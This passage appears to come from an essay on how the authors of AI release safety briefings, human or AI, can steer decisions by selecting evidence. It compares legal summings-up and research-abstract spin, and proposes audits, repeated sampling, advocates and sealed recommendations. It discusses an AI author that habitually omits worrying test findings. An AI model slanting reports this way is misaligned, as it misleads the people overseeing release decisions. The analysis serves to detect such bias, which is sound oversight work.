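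Scoring works better in theory than in practice. Suppose an author recommends 20 releases and gives each model a 95% probability of being safe. Two or more will turn out unsafe 26% of the time if that figure is right, and 61% of the time if the true probability is 90%. Two bad releases would therefore be weak evidence against the author, and models that are refused release provide no outcomes to score. The selection of evidence can also be scored to some extent. After an incident, investigators can check whether the file held a warning that the briefing left out, although many omitted findings look like warnings in hindsight.

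### The argument that silence hides influence

The case for saying that an evidence-only format hides the author's influence has three premises:

1. People test a recommendation when they see one.
2. They can't test a selection of evidence in the same way, because it makes no claim about what to decide.
3. A single briefing doesn't reveal its author's habits, so a critic who finds an omission can't tell whether the author leans towards approval.

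If all three are true, an author who stops making recommendations and instead steers readers by selecting the evidence is influencing them in a way nobody can check.

However, people may not check the recommendations they see, since participants in the experiments described earlier often followed wrong ones. But other people can check them too. A board member or regulator who reads the briefing a year later can ask why the author wrote "approve", even if nobody asked at the time.

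An auditor with the file can also check a selection by listing what the author left out and asking whether any reasonable standard would justify leaving it out. To test directly for steering, the auditor would have to compare the decisions of people who read different briefings. An 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 60% approval would require almost 100 readers for each briefing, and few companies have 200 qualified reviewers to spare. One competent person can test a recommendation by reading the file and seeing whether they agree.

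The premise about habits is weakest when the author is an AI, because a company can ask a model for 200 briefings of one file, while no court can ask a judge to summarise the same trial 200 times. If the log failures appear in 20 of the briefings and findings of similar importance appear in about 100, the model has a habit of omitting the failures, which a single briefing could not reveal. The company can also replace the log failures with a clean result and count how often that appears. A model that includes the clean result in 90% of its briefings and the failures in 40% is biased towards good news.

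Repetition has limits too, because a model that leaves out the log failures every time may have correctly judged them to be artefacts of the test, and only someone who studies the test can find out. Repetition also requires the company to have kept the file, the instructions and the same version of the model. The hiding argument therefore still holds, but in a narrower form. Leaving out the recommendation removes the easiest check, which people can begin without special access, and the remaining checks require the file and sometimes the model.

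### What English judges may say about the evidence

Judges in England give juries something close to an evidence-only briefing. At the end of a Crown Court trial, the judge explains the law and summarises the evidence in a speech called the *summing-up*. The jury alone decides the facts, and the House of Lords confirmed in 2005 that a judge may never direct a jury to convict.

In *The Crown Court Compendium*, a guide for judges, Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues (2024) advise judges to tell jurors that the summary may include unimportant evidence and leave out important evidence. The Judicial College (2026) updated the guide in March.

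Jurors have heard the whole case before the judge summarises it, whereas someone who reads a two-page safety briefing has usually not read the file. If a slanted summary can sway jurors, a slanted briefing should be at least as big a worry.

English courts used to tolerate strong opinions from judges. In *Rex v Cohen and Bateman* (1909), the appeal court accepted that a judge must sometimes express "extremely confident opinions", and assumed jurors knew they could disagree. By 2020, appeal judges found it hard to imagine a case in which a judge's personal view would be appropriate or helpful to the jury. Judges may still point out strengths and weaknesses on either side, and they don't have to make a weak case look stronger. A balanced summary is therefore closer to one that presents the evidence in proportion to its strength than to one that gives each side equal space.

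The English courts have moved towards an evidence-only format and treat the stated opinion as the greater danger, which counts against the hiding argument. But they also review what the judge included and how the judge worded it.

The Court of Appeal's *R v Fuad Awil* (2020) involves all of these kinds of influence. A jury had convicted Awil by ten votes to two of possessing a revolver and ammunition, which were in a bag. The main question was whether he had ever held the bag. A police officer testified that he had seen Awil lift a black strap over his head, but the officer did badly under cross-examination. The officer had written that he found the bag behind a wall, although a passer-by had handed it to him. He had also wrongly told colleagues over the radio that he saw Awil discard it. Neither of his statements mentioned that the passer-by had not seen Awil drop it.

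The trial judge repeated the evidence about the strap but left out almost all of these problems. He did mention the officer's mistake about finding the bag, and added that the officer had been "mortified" and had corrected it. He presented much of the prosecution's evidence as fact, but introduced Awil's with phrases such as "he said" and "according to". He also told the jury that part of Awil's explanation seemed "farfetched" to him, then asked a series of sceptical questions.

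The next morning, the jurors sent the judge a note asking how far they could treat Awil's "farfetched account", "in the judge's words", as proof of his guilt, and whether they should decide possession entirely on the officer's assertion about the strap. They had noticed the judge's opinion and knew it was his. They did not mention the problems he had left out, though two questions are weak evidence of what 12 people remembered.

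Awil's barrister noticed the omissions and, as soon as the jury retired, told the judge that the summary had ignored his cross-examination. The judge refused to correct it. The Court of Appeal quashed the conviction because of the summing-up as a whole, although it said some of the faults would not have justified this on their own.

Influence that builds up from many small choices is harder to object to. In *R v Aaron Hewson* (2023), a sexual assault case that reached the Court of Appeal, the trial judge had warned jurors in writing that his view of the evidence didn't bind them. He then made comments that almost all went against the defendant, often using the words "you may think", which the appeal judges said a jury could easily hear as "I, the judge, think".

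The judge's summary in Hewson's trial also left out part of a signed statement in which one complainant had contradicted her later evidence. The Court of Appeal said an otherwise balanced summary would not necessarily have had to include it. But after so many one-sided comments, jurors might have thought the point unimportant because the judge had not mentioned it. Hewson's barrister did not object when the judge asked for corrections. The appeal judges did not blame him, because it is difficult to object on the spot to the overall effect of many remarks.

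Access to the original evidence does not excuse a one-sided summary. CaseMine's *NCL v R* (2025) describes a trial in which the judge summarised the prosecution witnesses in detail but did not summarise the defendant's account, instead telling jurors to read the defendant's police interview for themselves. The appeal court found that inadequate and quashed the conviction, partly for this reason and partly because the judge had pointed out differences between the interview and the defendant's testimony without the proper safeguards. By the same reasoning, a company could not defend a one-sided safety briefing by saying the full file was available.

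### The American limit on stated opinions

Federal judges in the United States could openly tell jurors what they thought of the evidence, as long as they made clear that the jury decided the facts. The Supreme Court set a limit on this in *Quercia v. United States* (1933), a narcotics case. The trial judge had told the jury that the defendant wiped his hands while testifying, and that this was "almost always an indication of lying". He said he thought every word of the defendant's testimony was a lie, except where it agreed with the government's witnesses, but that this opinion did not bind the jury.

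The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a judge may analyse the evidence but may not distort it or add to it, and that the theory about hand-wiping was an addition. The Court said that reminding jurors they could disagree did not cure the error, because they were likely to remember the theory.

Few influences could be easier to check than this one. The judge stated his opinion, gave his reason and said the opinion was his own, so the higher court could quote his statement. But none of that helped the defendant at the trial. Even when a later reviewer can easily check a stated opinion, the person making the decision may find it hard to resist.

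English judges reached a similar view of reminders. In *Regina v Gilbey* (1990), the appeal court warned that repeating "it is a matter for the jury" does not save a fundamentally unbalanced summing-up. The High Court of Australia quashed a conviction in 2019 because the summing-up was so unbalanced that it seemed intended to persuade the jury of the defendant's guilt. Ending a safety briefing with "the decision is yours" would presumably give its reader no more protection.

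### What makes a summary reviewable

The appeal courts could review these summaries because they had a transcript of what the judge said and a record of the evidence, and because the defendant had good reason to object. Each of these safeguards can fail. Legal Futures' *CA slates barristers whose failures led it to wrongly quash conviction* describes how an incomplete transcript misled the Court of Appeal into quashing a conviction. The transcript omitted the judge's summary of the defendant's evidence, and three barristers who had been at the trial wrongly confirmed that the judge had never given one.

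A few days later, one of the barristers appeared before the trial judge in another case, and the judge happened to ask about the appeal. She checked her notes and the audio recording, which showed that she had summarised the evidence after all, and the appeal court reversed its decision. The recording made the correction possible, but nobody would have listened to it if the judge and the barrister hadn't happened to meet.

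Appeal courts also correct only serious faults. The New Law Journal's *Criminal Litigation* (2008) reports a decision that anyone could improve any summing-up with hindsight, and that this falls far short of making a conviction unsafe. According to *Reynolds v Regina* (2019), courts should be slow to criticise details if the judge covered the main points and kept a proper balance. A reviewer applying this standard would probably object to a briefing with ten reassuring findings and no worrying ones, but would accept both the six-and-four and the seven-and-three briefings, which lead a trusting reader to opposite decisions on the invented file.

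A company that approves AI models can easily meet two of the three conditions, because briefings are already in writing and the company can preserve the file. Finding someone with a motive to object is harder. The team that built the model has good reason to complain about a briefing that is too gloomy, but the people put at risk by one that is too reassuring are mostly outside the company and will never see it. In the English system, acquittals are almost always final, so appeals mainly correct summaries that favoured the prosecution, and those that favoured the defence mostly go uncorrected.

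### Rewriting other people's summaries

Reviewers can audit a selection of evidence without a court. The Association of Health Care Journalists describes the No-Spin Evidence Review, whose experts examine large randomised trials of social programmes and rewrite the abstracts where necessary. The Coalition for Evidence-Based Policy, a nonprofit, publishes the review, and the philanthropy Arnold Ventures funds it.

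One trial studied home visits to low-income mothers by doulas, who support women around childbirth. The original abstract listed several benefits among mothers with a history of risk-taking, including less aggression towards their toddlers. The review judged this abstract inaccurate. According to the review's own version, the visits had a statistically significant effect on only one of nine outcomes after 30 months, possibly by chance. Even if the visits had no effect, nine independent outcomes would have a 37% chance of producing at least one significant result at the usual 5% level (1 − 0.95⁹).

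The review is good evidence that people can test a selection. Its experts can compare the abstract with the full results, and sometimes with a public registration that lists the outcomes researchers planned to measure. They can also name the main outcome, mark the others as exploratory and add limitations such as a high dropout rate.

But this checking takes paid experts with enough time. Jon Baron, the coalition's president, doubts that even leading specialists usually check whether a study was registered. Reviewers of AI models would also need access to confidential files, and many developers' tests have no public list of planned outcomes.

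Measures gentler than rewriting may not be enough. Ghannad and colleagues ran a randomised trial of an editorial intervention against spin in the conclusions of abstracts and found no significant effect (*An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature*). That doesn't prove that rewriting works better, since the No-Spin review has not been tested this way, but a company should probably not expect much from asking its authors to be balanced.

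### What each remedy would fix

The easiest remedy is for the author to state the selection rule. In the invented file, a reader who knows the rule can sometimes recover the full 94% from a slanted briefing. A checker can also apply the rule to the file and see whether it selects the same ten findings. This check works for an exact rule, such as "worrying findings first, then the most recent reassuring ones", but not for "the most important findings", which two honest people could apply differently. Someone also has to set the rule before the author reads the file, or the author can pick whichever rule produces the desired briefing. An AI's instructions are only part of its rule, since a reader can't tell from them how the model judges importance.

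A list of omitted findings helps readers notice what is missing. Enke's one-line reminder reduced selection neglect, and a list would also give readers information they could use to correct for the omissions. The list takes little space. In a 120-word briefing with room for ten 12-word findings, the author could instead report five findings in full and list the other 15 in four words each, such as "activity log interrupted, unexplained". A reader who could tell from each entry whether the finding was reassuring or worrying could count all 20 and arrive at 94%.

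Real files hold thousands of results, so the author would have to group them, and grouping is another kind of selection. A list also can't include problems that nobody recorded. An author might include an awkward finding so they could later say that the briefing disclosed it. A later critic could still quote from the list.

Comparing two independently written briefings is the closest thing to a direct test for steering. If they lead to different decisions, the evidence is closely balanced or at least one author has slanted it, and the decision-maker should look at the file. Agreement is less informative, because both briefings can lead to the same wrong decision. Suppose two authors each draw ten findings at random from the invented file and give them to separate readers who don't consider what was left out. The full file supports approval, but both readers will refuse 46% of the time, and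 both will approve only 11% of the time. They will disagree 44% of the time.

A single reader who gets both briefings does better, because together they cover 15 of the 20 findings on average. The main weakness is that two AI authors may not be independent, since even different models tend to leave out the same things. A human and an AI would make a better pair, if the human reads the file and not just the AI's briefing.

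Opposed advocates go further, because each has the job of finding what the other left out. *Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) gives an economic reason for using them. In a simplified example, a company can pay investigators only according to its decision. Searching for evidence on either side costs 1 and succeeds half the time. If the investigators find evidence on both sides or on neither, the company keeps to its default, such as further testing.

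A single investigator who earns a bonus whenever the company departs from the default has a 50% chance of earning it if they search one side. Searching both sides also gives a 50% chance of finding evidence on exactly one, so the second search adds a cost but no expected income. Suppose instead that two advocates each earn a bonus only if their own side wins. When both search, each wins 25% of the time, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins. Any bonus above 4 therefore makes both searches worthwhile.

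A company doesn't have to pay an AI model to search, so this reason for using advocates applies mainly to people. The stronger reason for AI is that a model assigned to argue for refusal can stand in for the missing party who would have a motive to object.

If each briefing has room for ten findings, an advocate for approval would report ten of the invented file's reassuring findings, and an advocate for refusal would report all eight worrying ones. A reader who treats these 18 findings as the whole file gets odds of 4 to 1, or 80%, and wrongly refuses. A reader who knows that the file has 20 findings can infer that the other two are reassuring, because the advocate for refusal had room for two more worrying findings and reported none. That raises the probability to 94%. Readers who see two full briefings may wrongly assume that the evidence is evenly matched.

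The last remedy keeps the recommendation but seals it until the decision-maker has recorded a view. The recommendation then can't influence that first judgement, but others can still quote, test and score it later. Sealing it can also reveal a problem with how the findings were selected. Someone who reads the six-and-four briefing would write down "refuse, 80%". If the author has read the whole file, applies the same threshold and recommends approval, the decision-maker has good reason to ask about the ten missing findings.

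Agreement would be much less reassuring, because an author who slants the evidence towards approval will probably recommend approval too. A sealed recommendation from a second person who has read the file would be a better check. Decision-makers may also defend the view they have written down instead of reconsidering it, so a company might require them to explain any disagreement in writing.

### When disclosing an interest backfires

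A company could also disclose the author's interests, for example by stating that the team that built the model wrote the briefing. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore found in 2005 that such disclosure can make matters worse. In their experiment, people estimated the value of the coins in a jar after a brief look from a distance. Advisers who had seen the jar up close suggested a value. Some advisers earned more if the estimate was accurate, and others if it was high. Only some estimators learned that their adviser would gain from a high estimate.

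Advisers who gained from high estimates exaggerated more when the estimators knew about this incentive. The estimators discounted the advice, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. If disclosure leads an adviser to add another $4 and the estimator to take off only another $2, the estimate ends up $2 further from the truth. On average, estimators earned less and advisers earned more with disclosure. Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers exaggerate to offset the discount they expect, and that they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned.

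The advisers gave a single number, which is more like a recommendation than a selection of evidence. The estimators could at least subtract something from that number, but a decision-maker who learns that the development team wrote the briefing doesn't know which findings are missing or how much to adjust. An AI author might not exaggerate in response to disclosure as people do. A company could test this by generating briefings with and without the disclosure and comparing what the model leaves out.
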